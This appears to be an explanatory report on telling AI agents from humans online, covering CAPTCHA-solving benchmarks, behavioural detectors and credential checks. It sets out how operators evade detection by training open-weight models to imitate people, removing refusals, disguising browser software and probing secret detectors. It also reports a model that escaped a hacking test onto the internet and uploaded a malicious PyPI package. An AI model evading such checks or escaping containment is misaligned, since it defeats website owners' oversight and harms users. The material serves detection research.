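A bot can get past a CAPTCHA that no software can solve if its operator pays a person to solve it. Companies that sell this service send each puzzle to a worker, often in a country with low wages, and return the answer. In 2010 Marti Motoyama and colleagues found that these companies charged roughly $1 per thousand solutions. Better puzzles can't prevent this, because a human solves them.

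The free image models cost only a little electricity to run, but leading AI models can be far more expensive. Salman and Bicakci estimate that one solver based on GPT-4o costs $2.40 per hundred puzzles, and that another based on hosted models costs $3 to $13. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave reCAPTCHA puzzles to Claude Sonnet 5, the cost averaged 15 cents for each puzzle of the easier type and 27 cents for the harder one. That is $150 to $270 per thousand, more than a hundred times the price of human labour in 2010. Claude solved only about half of the harder puzzles, so each correct answer to those cost about 53 cents.

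A CAPTCHA therefore adds a small cost to each attempt. A tenth of a cent would have made Storm's spam unprofitable, but it makes no difference to an operator who is paid for completed surveys, or who needs one account and will use it for months.

CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published figures for bots. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got 50% to 84% of it right, depending on the CAPTCHA and the setting. Bots took less than a second and got up to 99.8% right. The gap was smaller on reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. People took 15 to 26 seconds with 81% accuracy, and bots took 17.5 seconds with 85% accuracy.

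Suppose the website in the first section's example shows an image puzzle to all its 10,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents. The humans spend almost 42 hours on it in total if each takes 15 seconds. Solving a thousand puzzles costs the agents' operators $1.

### How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

Most of the solvers described so far were built only to solve CAPTCHAs. An AI agent encounters a CAPTCHA during another task, and has to understand the instructions, work the controls and submit an answer before time runs out.

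AI agents were bad at solving CAPTCHAs in 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 kinds of puzzle, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%. Each agent seems to have attempted each kind of puzzle only once, so 40% would be 8 puzzles out of 20, and the agent's true success rate could have been between about 20% and 60%.

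In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model separately on each of 20 CAPTCHA tasks. It solved more than 96% of the simplest CAPTCHAs, but as few as 2.5% of those that required several steps or physical actions such as dragging.

The most detailed later results come from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*. They tested several models on 200 puzzles of each of 20 kinds, most of which had a clear counterpart in *Open CaptchaWorld*. They also trained an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on similar puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved on the first attempt.

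| Puzzle | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Trained open-weight model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out an animal | 98.5 | 90.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Match a rotation | 22.0 | 70.0 | 40.5 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Slide a piece into place | 13.5 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Add up dice | 9.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 83.0 |
| Select all matching patches | 9.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 73.5 |
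| All 20 kinds | 49.4 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 71.7 | 94.1 |

The small open-weight model did slightly better overall than the best hosted one. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result: training raised an open-weight Qwen model from 39.3% to 84.2%, well above GPT-5.4 at 56.8%. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes a trained solver that reached 71.0% on puzzles from real websites without using any hosted model. An operator therefore loses no CAPTCHA-solving ability by using an open-weight model trained for the task, even though open-weight models lag behind hosted ones at most tasks.

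Some of the improvement from training in *CaptchaArena* came simply from the model learning to finish the puzzles. Before training, it solved only 11.4% of them, mainly because it usually stopped without pressing the submit button. Training also taught it to see better, but what it learned carried over poorly to unfamiliar puzzles. After training, it solved only 20.0% of another collection, which includes puzzles based on those of real websites.

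A website can still gain time by changing its puzzles, though perhaps not much. Salman and Bicakci built a solver from open-weight models that keeps learning as it works. It usually learned to recognize a new kind of object after one or two puzzles. In a simulated year, the CAPTCHA's owner altered the pictures every month to confuse the solver, and the solver recovered every time.

### Setting more puzzles

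Von Ahn and colleagues proposed setting more puzzles when people solve them only slightly more often than programs do. In *CaptchaArena*, people solved 94.1% of the puzzles and the trained model solved 71.7%. If a website set one such puzzle and allowed no second attempt, 590 of the 10,000 humans and 283 of the 1,000 agents in the first section's example would fail, so only 32% of those who failed would be AI.

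With 25 puzzles and a pass mark of 22, the formula gives a pass rate of about 94% for people and 5% for agents. That separates the two groups far better, but few people would solve 25 puzzles to post a comment. Also, 37% of the visitors who failed would be human. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally good at the puzzles and that each result is independent. The human score comes from only two annotators, who were probably more patient than ordinary visitors.

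A CAPTCHA would need fewer puzzles if agents were much worse at solving them. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a puzzle in which a word, an object or a walking figure consists of moving dots against a background of other moving dots. No single frame shows the shape, but people see it as soon as the dots move. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent managed 20.8%, barely better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. With four of these puzzles in a row, people would pass more than 98% of the time and the best agent about 0.2% of the time.

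The researchers also showed the agents the same shapes without the moving background. GPT-5.4's score rose from 16.8% to 61.7%, so the background caused most of the difficulty rather than the web page or the choice of answers.

This is the most promising capability test among these studies, but the researchers tried it only on general-purpose agents, with models from spring 2026 or earlier. Purpose-built software broke most of the earlier CAPTCHAs, and the researchers did not try to write any for this test. The designers say they do not claim that machines will never solve the puzzles.

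### What the latest models still get wrong

None of the published CAPTCHA tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at visual tasks than their predecessors. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, and people 87.2%. On questions comparing distances with a threshold, it scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, and none of the questions was a CAPTCHA. Still, *CaptchaArena*'s scores for GPT-5.4 probably understate what a current model could do.

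Puzzles that require scanning a picture carefully may block AI agents for longer. Even the best model failed most of the questions in *An Exam for Active Observers*, the July 2026 test with the tangled loops.

Time limits can also stop AI agents. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's study, Claude Sonnet 5 got 95.5% of the easier reCAPTCHA puzzles right but took an average of 38 seconds on each. The harder ones took 84 seconds, and a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. In the study's tests on a live page, all of Claude's failures were timeouts. The free image models needed less than a second per puzzle.

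Something similar happened by accident to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. During a test of its hacking ability at Anthropic, it got onto the open internet and tried to register with PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, it read the letters in one CAPTCHA but got stuck on another, and its attempts fill hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of it going over the same few shapes, unable to decide which was the odd one out, until the puzzle expired. The CAPTCHA only delayed the model, which eventually uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

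### Agents that decline CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA can also stop an agent that is able to solve it, because some developers train or instruct their hosted agents not to solve CAPTCHAs. When OpenAI launched its browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA. In October 2025, Google listed bypassing CAPTCHAs among the risky actions that developers can block when they build on its computer-use model. Anthropic has promised that its crawlers won't bypass CAPTCHAs, but the promise doesn't cover Claude's browsers.

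A CAPTCHA tests these agents' safety behaviour, although it appears to test their capability. The website's owner sees only that the visitor did not get through, and may conclude that the puzzle is too hard for AI even though the agent never attempted it.

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues wrote that a website could add a tag to its pages asking search engines to stay away. Large companies' bots respected the tag, but it was only a request, and they wrote that a website needed a CAPTCHA to be certain of keeping bots out. That contrast now looks out of date, because a CAPTCHA is also only a request to a hosted agent that could solve it but declines.

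Hosted agents do not reliably decline CAPTCHAs. In July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent clicked through Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" check, according to the Rutgers University notes, though OpenAI could argue that its policy didn't apply because the check involved no puzzle. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 191 of the 200 easier puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave it, so it declined at most nine. GPT-5.4 solved 98.5% of the animal puzzles in *CaptchaArena*, so it declined at most 1.5%. Both studies used puzzles the researchers had collected or made, and the models might decline more often on a live website.

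Refusals don't stop agents on refusal-free models, even if refusing models always refuse. Suppose every agent on a refusing model declined the CAPTCHA, and every other agent solved it 71.7% of the time, like the trained model in *CaptchaArena*. If 90% of the 1,000 agents ran refusing models, the CAPTCHA would stop 928 of them. If only 20% did, it would stop 426, even though the puzzle and the models' ability to read it were unchanged. The website's operators would probably blame better computer vision and make the puzzles harder. Harder puzzles would stop few of the additional agents getting through, but would block many more people than before.

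An operator may not need to remove refusals. The free image models that passed 92.6% of reCAPTCHA sessions only match pictures with words and have no safety training that could make them refuse. Most of the software that has broken CAPTCHAs since 2003 also lacks such training.

Some newer benchmarks, such as *HLL* (2026), check both an agent's answer and how it carries out the task. Checking the process can catch an agent that answers correctly, whether or not its model would ever refuse a request.

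### What CAPTCHAs cost disabled people

Some people cannot pass a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn and colleagues already noted that colour-blind people might fail a test that involved telling colours apart. Their definition of a CAPTCHA requires only that some share of the population can pass, so a test that excludes every blind person can still qualify.

Websites often offer audio CAPTCHAs for people who can't see the visual ones. In 2009 Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested audio CAPTCHAs on more than 150 people and found them harder and slower than visual ones, for both blind and sighted users. Redesigned controls raised blind participants' success rate by 59%, so poor design caused much of the difficulty. Audio CAPTCHAs also depend on the listener's language, and people who are both deaf and blind can't use them.

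Many of the puzzles that agents still find hard are also hard for some people with disabilities. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a solver that scored 46.8%, compared with 25.0% for an ordinary agent running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The solver still struggled with exact counting, precise positions and clicking in a fixed order. A website could use more puzzles of that kind, but the researchers warn that crowded pictures and precise movements may burden legitimate users disproportionately. Someone with a tremor may be unable to drag a slider to within a few pixels, and a blind person cannot solve the moving-dot puzzle.

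These people also have more reason than most to use an AI agent. A blind person might ask one to fill in a form whose layout their screen reader can't handle. If the agent follows its developer's policy and hands the CAPTCHA back, the user is left with the one part of the form they can't do. A spammer can avoid this problem by using a refusal-free model, which won't hand the CAPTCHA back on policy grounds.

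## Tests of how a visitor types, clicks and solves

When software solves a puzzle as often as people do, the answer does little to distinguish them, but a website operator can still examine how the visitor reached it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that a check on typing and pasting was the most effective test they tried in online surveys. Tests of how a visitor completes a task don't depend on refusals.

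### What a website records

A script on the page logs key presses, pointer movements, clicks and scrolling, with times in milliseconds. Software then turns the log into numbers, called features, such as the average time a key stays down, how much that time varies, or how sharply the pointer's path curves.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post on a forum. They sent seven AI agents to it about 1,000 times each and collected 546 recordings from 56 students. The students moved the pointer in continuous paths, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the spot it clicked. Three agents pasted their text, and Claude's usually filled in a field without any keystrokes, as in Xu and Malkin's survey. Manus typed, with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed far more slowly and less regularly, and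 they often pressed one key before releasing the last. ChatGPT's agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

A classifier learns from recordings whose source the researchers know. Wang and colleagues used one made of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether keys stay down for less than 20 milliseconds, and its result raises or lowers the visitor's score for each possible source. The classifier turns the total scores into probabilities. Lowering the probability at which a site blocks visitors as agents catches more agents but also blocks more people.

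The classifier's average F1 score was 0.999 out of 1 at telling the seven agents and humans apart. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task they had left out of its training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers the score, so the classifier may have been better at separating agents from people. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to perform best, or one minute with fingerprints, and many visitors post a comment in less time than that.

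### Whether the software or the model leaves the traces

Most of these traces come from the software that controls the browser, so an agent running a different model would leave them too. Choudhary and colleagues attributed their detectors' success to Playwright, a tool that many agents use to operate web pages. Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. The detectors still caught every agent when the researchers replayed recorded human movements through Playwright.

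An operator who switched to a refusal-free model but kept the same browser software would therefore be no harder to detect. The share of agents on refusing models, *r* in the first section's formula, would no longer matter. However, the people in this study were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did other tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

The study also found that when detectors could only label visitors "human" or "bot", three of the four types mistook 30% to 39% of AI agents for humans, because agents behave unlike the older bots. Websites can avoid this mistake by adding "agent" as a third label, which eliminated the problem in the study.

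An operator can also change the browser software, whatever model the agent uses. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues built an agent to imitate people in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026). It got past existing detectors in a small number of test sessions and reached 89% of the pages in a set of tasks on live websites, though the timing between its actions still differed from people's. Less careful disguises can backfire, and Fayolle found that tools meant to hide agents often made them easier to detect.

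The model itself leaves some traces. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 hosted and open-weight models with the same agent software on Wikipedia and Amazon. A classifier using only the agents' actions and timing identified the easiest model with an F1 score of 0.96 and the hardest with 0.45. The most useful clue was tempo, such as how long a model paused before acting. But a classifier trained on one agent program did little better than chance on another, and models it had never seen were much harder to recognise. The study included no people, so it doesn't show whether these traces distinguish models from humans.

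*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also reports telling six agents apart and links their mouse and keyboard patterns to whether they read a page from screenshots or from its code.

### Thirty psychology tasks

An operator can make an agent's mouse movements more humanlike, but it may be harder to disguise how the model makes decisions. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* with CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 tasks that each take less than a minute. The set combines picture CAPTCHAs with standard psychology experiments on memory, perception, planning and decision-making. The researchers compared 97 people recruited through Prolific with 150 agent runs, 50 each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

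In one task, the player draws ten times from four decks of cards, some riskier than others. The result is how much the player wins, and the process features include how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss. In the CAPTCHAs, the process features include the order in which someone clicks the pictures.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier using only the results of those tasks had an average AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing (0.5). Adding the process features raised this to 0.88. The process features added less on the other 17 tasks, because results alone already gave 0.80.

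An AUROC of 0.88 is impressive for a task that takes under a minute, but it is too low for a website to block visitors based on their results. If people's and agents' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a test with this AUROC would catch about half the agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. In the first section's example, the website would catch about 500 agents and wrongly flag 500 people. As with CAPTCHAs, giving visitors several tasks would separate the two groups better but take more of everyone's time.

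Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, also known as Roundtable, which sells bot detection. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents are still detectable.

### Whether open models act more like people

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* says that a small open-weight Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) acts more like a human than the leading hosted models do. The evidence comes from three tasks that the researchers could present as text. For each process feature, they divided the difference between the model's average and the human average by the standard deviation, so a score of 0 means the averages are the same.

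| Model | Revealing hidden numbers | Choosing card decks | Sorting cards | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

Qwen was closest to human behavior on average, but on each task one of the hosted models was closer. Claude came last mainly because of the card decks. The figures suggest that more capable models do not automatically behave more like people, but they are weak evidence that small open models behave more like people than larger ones.

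Although Qwen was closer to humans on average, a classifier that combined the three tasks labeled it human in only 6.8% of runs, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5 and none for the other two hosted models. An operator who picked an ordinary small model for that reason would still fail the test most of the time.

### CAPTCHAs that check the solution's path

A website can add a check on how the visitor solves the puzzle to an ordinary CAPTCHA. In June 2026 the benchmark *HLL* tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle, first on clean pages and then on pages cluttered with irrelevant or misleading content. For eight of these kinds, the researchers also ran a version that accepted a correct answer only if the trace, the record of the agent's actions, was valid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

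| Agent's model | Ten kinds, clean page | Ten kinds, cluttered page | Eight kinds, answer only | Eight kinds, answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
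| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Clutter had a modest effect, and none on GPT-5.4, while harder puzzles had a larger one. On the five kinds of puzzle that had a harder variant, Claude Opus 4.6's solve rate fell from about 98% to 62%, GPT-5.4's from 79% to 37%, and Gemini's from 74% to 24%. Unlike a harder puzzle, a check on the trace requires no extra work from an honest visitor.

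The rules for a valid trace depended on the puzzle. A slider had to move in a continuous drag without sudden jumps. In puzzles where the visitor clicked icons in order, the clicks could not all land at almost the same offset from each icon's centre. In puzzles with movable pieces, every move had to be legal. For some puzzles, the check also rejected visitors who kept repeating the same mistake.

The agents' failures may reflect how they operate a page more than what they can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the sliders when only the answer counted, but 10% when how it dragged the slider counted too. An operator could probably fix much of this gap with better control software, without changing the model. The main results cover only agents, so they give no false positive rate. A person might well repeat a mistake, or drag a slider jerkily on a slow computer.

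### Training a model to pass

A second reason open weights matter to process tests is that an operator who has them can train the model to behave like a person, as well as remove its refusals.

Rmus and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, four from the Qwen family and one Llama. Before they trained the models, their classifier mistook them for humans in about 11% of runs on average. Training the models to imitate people's choices raised this to 42%. Training them to match the features the classifier measured raised it to 66%, and to 90.5% for the best model. If all 1,000 agents in the first section's example ran on models trained to match those features, the website would miss about 660 of them, compared with about 110 before training.

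The improvement shrank when the test changed. Models trained on some features of a task passed as human in 39% of runs when the classifier used other features of the same task, and in 20% on a different task. The classifier had not been trained on examples of these models. A website that retrained its detector on such examples would probably catch more of the models, if it could get them.

Operators who use hosted models have fewer options. Some providers let customers train a model, but only by the methods they offer, and the training that reached 66% requires direct access to the weights. An operator who only needs better mouse movements can still use a hosted model, because separate software produces the movements. An operator could also use a hosted model to write the text and a small, specially trained one to pass the test.

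### Secret detectors

Websites don't have to announce which features they measure. Roundtable argues that its approach works as long as the agent doesn't know how it will be judged, and that imitating all of human psychology is far harder than solving a CAPTCHA. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of a word's letters, and they slow down when the word "blue" appears in green. An ordinary agent has no reason to slow down. Anyone could write a program that slows down in the right places, but it would help with only that task. Rmus and colleagues suggest that websites could keep generating new tasks.

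Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* also argues that most fraudsters would look for an easier target, because they can copy a stolen password instantly but would have to work to imitate a person's behaviour. That is plausible for cheap spam but less so for an operator who wants access to one particular website.

Such an operator does not need to know the features. They can open many accounts, see which ones the website blocks and keep the behaviour that gets through. They can also pay people to use the website and record what they do. The drop to 20% on unfamiliar tasks is less reassuring here because a real website has only a few tasks, such as signing up and posting, and the operator can practise those.

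Replayed recordings did not fool Choudhary and colleagues' detectors, but those detectors relied on traces left by Playwright, which the operator can replace. A website can slow down an operator's probing of its detector by waiting before it acts on a low score, so that the operator can't tell which behaviour caused the block, but it has to put up with the agent in the meantime.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking a detector's accuracy, a complaint Westwood made about Prolific's tool. People whom the detector wrongly blocks cannot know what they did to look like a machine.

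### Results outside the laboratory

There is little independent evidence from working websites. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots on their test site, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception was Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare. These controls mainly block known bots by name, so the result is weak evidence of how well Cloudflare's paid products or its newer system for recording typing would work.

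Roundtable, which sells a rival to Google's reCAPTCHA, reports that reCAPTCHA gave OpenAI's Operator a high "human" score even though the agent clicked the exact centre of buttons and kept pasting text. The demonstration covered only one agent.

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, four classifiers recognised every human visit in the test, and their only mistakes were between agents and simpler bots. But the test included only 24 human visits, and a detector that wrongly flags 12% of people would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

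None of these studies measured both a detection rate and a false positive rate on a working website's ordinary traffic. Doing so would be hard because nobody knows for certain which visitors are agents.

### People who look like agents

Many people who use assistive technology also show the behaviors that identified agents in Wang and colleagues' study. Someone with a screen reader may navigate by keyboard and never move the pointer. Dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once, much like a paste. Password managers fill in fields without keystrokes, so even people without disabilities sometimes look like Claude's agent.

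The researchers' human samples don't show how often detectors make these mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied undergraduates. Nilforushan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.58% for a combination of detectors, but they measured it on recordings from the same group and note that it doesn't cover users of assistive tools.

A low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 200 of a website's 10,000 human visitors use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags half of them and 2.58% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate would be only 3.5%, which the website might find acceptable even though it would be shutting out 100 of the 200 visitors who use assistive technology.

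Psychology tasks could exclude some people. A colour-blind visitor may struggle with the Stroop task, and someone with a poor memory may do badly on a digit-recall test. Rmus and colleagues acknowledge that "human-like" in their study means similar to one small group of participants.

### Privacy

A process test may require a website to record everything a visitor does, in some cases for the whole visit. Typing rhythm is a biometric, though Roundtable describes its method as less invasive than biometric scans or tracking cookies. Wang and colleagues took their typing measures from research on recognising individuals by how they type, so a log detailed enough to show that a visitor is human might also identify that person.

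Psychology tasks could reveal more personal information about visitors. The task in which visitors reveal hidden numbers comes from a study of impulsiveness in current and former drug users. Ten rounds are probably too few to say anything reliable about one person, but a company that tests the same visitor on many websites could collect far more.

A website could reduce the risk by calculating the features in the visitor's browser, deleting the log and keeping only the score. But it would then have no recordings to retrain the detector on when agents change.

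### People who send an agent on purpose

Even a perfect process test would flag an agent that a blind person had asked to fill in a form, because it detects whether software is operating the page, not whether the person behind it is honest. With a third label for agents, as in Choudhary and colleagues' study, a website could at least let agents read pages or buy things while keeping them out of polls and comments.

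Detection also puts people who delegate tasks to agents at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could identify the model behind a visiting agent, then plant instructions known to work on that model. It could also show the agent confusing pages that increase its computing use, at its user's expense. Simple attempts to disguise the model worked only until the researchers retrained their classifier.

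## Proofs of identity, device and payment

A credential test, unlike a process test, can treat a blind person's agent differently from a spammer's. The blind person probably already has the phone number, payment card or identity document the website asks for and can let the agent use it. A spammer who wants 10,000 accounts may need 10,000 such credentials.

The operator's choice of model doesn't change the result of these checks, so *r*, the share of agents on refusing models, no longer matters. A code from a text message, for example, is the same six digits whether Claude or a refusal-free model types it in. More capable models don't help the operator much either. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that AI can't pass as a person offline or forge modern cryptographic signatures, and that websites can rely on those two limits. Forgery could become possible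 if someone found a faster way to solve the mathematical problems behind the signatures, and issuers would then have to change their methods.

A credential test limits how many accounts an operator can afford, without trying to detect which of them use AI. How well it works depends on the price of one more credential, including stolen, rented and forged ones, and on how many honest people don't have a credential.

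### Phone numbers

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone. Typing in the code shows that someone could read messages sent to that number at that moment. For a fee, companies with racks of SIM cards receive the code on one of their own numbers and pass it to the customer.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what these companies charge for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

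| Country | Price per code | Platform | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Japanese and Australian numbers cost more because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID. But an operator doesn't have to buy numbers from the country they want to influence. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice. WhatsApp and Telegram tie each account to a visible number, so operators on those apps need local ones. This probably explains why prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the month before national elections, while the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

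The codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which cloud companies rent out in bulk, often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. Verasight's rule that survey participants need a number from a paid carrier would therefore stop cheap virtual numbers but not physical SIM cards.

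Blocking virtual numbers also turns away honest people who use them, and any phone check excludes people without a phone of their own. Adler and colleagues add that identifiers such as phone numbers can help companies track people online.

Governments can raise the price of verification codes. In April 2025 the UK passed Europe's first law against SIM farms. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, though sellers based in Russia still supply numbers from other countries.

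### What 10,000 accounts cost

If a seller charges for failed attempts, the phone codes for a set of accounts cost:

number of accounts × price per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Some websites charge a subscription instead. Twitter, now X, charged $8 a month when it relaunched its paid badge in December 2022, and its owner, Elon Musk, gave bots as one reason for the fee. The table compares the two tests, using that price as an example.

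| Test | Calculation | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| US phone code, 90% succeed | 10,000 × $0.26 / 0.90 | $2,889 |
| US phone code, 21% succeed | 10,000 × $0.26 / 0.21 | $12,381 |
| Japanese phone code, 90% succeed | 10,000 × $4.93 / 0.90 | $54,778 |
| Subscription, first month | 10,000 × $8 | $80,000 |
| Subscription, one year | 10,000 × $8 × 12 | $960,000 |

The phone figures are rough because the success rates come from two sellers' US Facebook codes, the prices are averages over many platforms, and nobody reports a success rate for Japan. If sellers refund failed attempts, the US codes cost $2,600 at either success rate. But the first month of the subscription costs about 28 times as much as the more reliable US codes, and the operator has to keep paying for it.

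A subscription also makes bans more expensive for the operator. Replacing 1,000 banned accounts costs about $290 if each needs a reliable US phone code and $8,000 if each needs a subscription.

Whether this deters an operator depends on what an account earns, as it did for spammers. An agent that gets $1.50 per survey earns back the price of a phone code with its first survey and a month's subscription with its sixth. At X's average price, phone codes for all 1,140 accounts in the fox8 botnet would have cost $114. Subscriptions would have cost $9,120 a month, which might have been too much for an operator promoting dubious websites.

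Honest users have to pay as well, and those on low incomes are the most likely to leave. Some websites check that a user has a valid payment card without charging it. This is cheaper for everyone, including the agent's operator, who can use virtual cards.

An operator can also buy ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes shops that advertise Gmail accounts from about $1.37, and accounts with Stripe, PayPal Business and Bank of America. Banks check their customers' identity, so if the shops deliver what they advertise, an operator can avoid even these stronger checks by buying an account.

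### Device keys and phone farms

Most recent phones have a protected chip that holds a secret key. When an app requests device attestation, the phone uses this key to sign a statement that it is a genuine device running unmodified software, and the website checks the signature. An agent on a rented server has no such chip, but its operator can buy a phone and have the agent control the app on it.

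Sellers of phone codes already own some of the equipment, since the University of Cambridge team found that high-quality verifications require huge banks of phones. How much device attestation adds to the price of an account depends on how many accounts a website allows on each phone. If a used phone costs $50, the phones for 10,000 accounts cost $50,000 when the website allows ten accounts per phone and $500,000 when it allows only one. But a limit of one turns away families who share a phone and people who bought theirs from another user. The operator can use the same phones on other websites and sell them afterwards, so the real cost per account is lower.

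Device attestation excludes people whose phones are too old or who have replaced the manufacturer's software. It also gives Apple and Google, whose software runs on nearly all phones, a say in who can use a website.

### Identity documents and faces

A website that asks for a photo of a driving licence and a matching selfie collects the visitor's name and face, which is more than it needs to establish that a person is there. It also receives only images, which AI can produce. In 2024 Adler and colleagues reported that AI tools could already make a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed licence, and that criminals could buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

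Video calls used to be stronger evidence. US government guidance suggested asking applicants to move their heads or raise their eyes to show that the video was live. Adler and colleagues warned that AI avatars could increasingly imitate such movements. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, according to a post quoted in Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026).

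Documents with chips are much harder to fake. A modern passport's chip stores the holder's details and photo along with the issuing country's digital signature, which a phone can read and a website can check. Many US identity cards have no such chip, so US websites often rely on a photo or video. A genuine chip shows only that someone is holding the passport, so the website still has to compare the photo with a live face or accept that some visitors will use borrowed or stolen passports.

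Governments are also putting signed documents on phones. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer an identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official documents and can show a website just one detail, such as that the user is over 18. The deadline is a few weeks away, so websites can't yet assume that visitors from every member state have access to one. Using the wallet is voluntary, but very large platforms must accept it from users who want to log in with it.

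According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one.

Proof that a visitor is over 18 also doesn't prevent them from opening 50 accounts. To limit accounts, a website has to recognise a person who comes back, ideally without learning who they are.

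### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the person can use it on many websites without revealing their identity. One way to build such a system works as follows:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. It might look at a passport, scan part of the body or ask existing members.
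2. The person's phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. It can note that someone has enrolled with a certain passport without noting which key they added.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
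4. The phone also combines the private key with the website's name to compute a number called a nullifier, which the website stores. If the person tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same nullifier, and the website can refuse.

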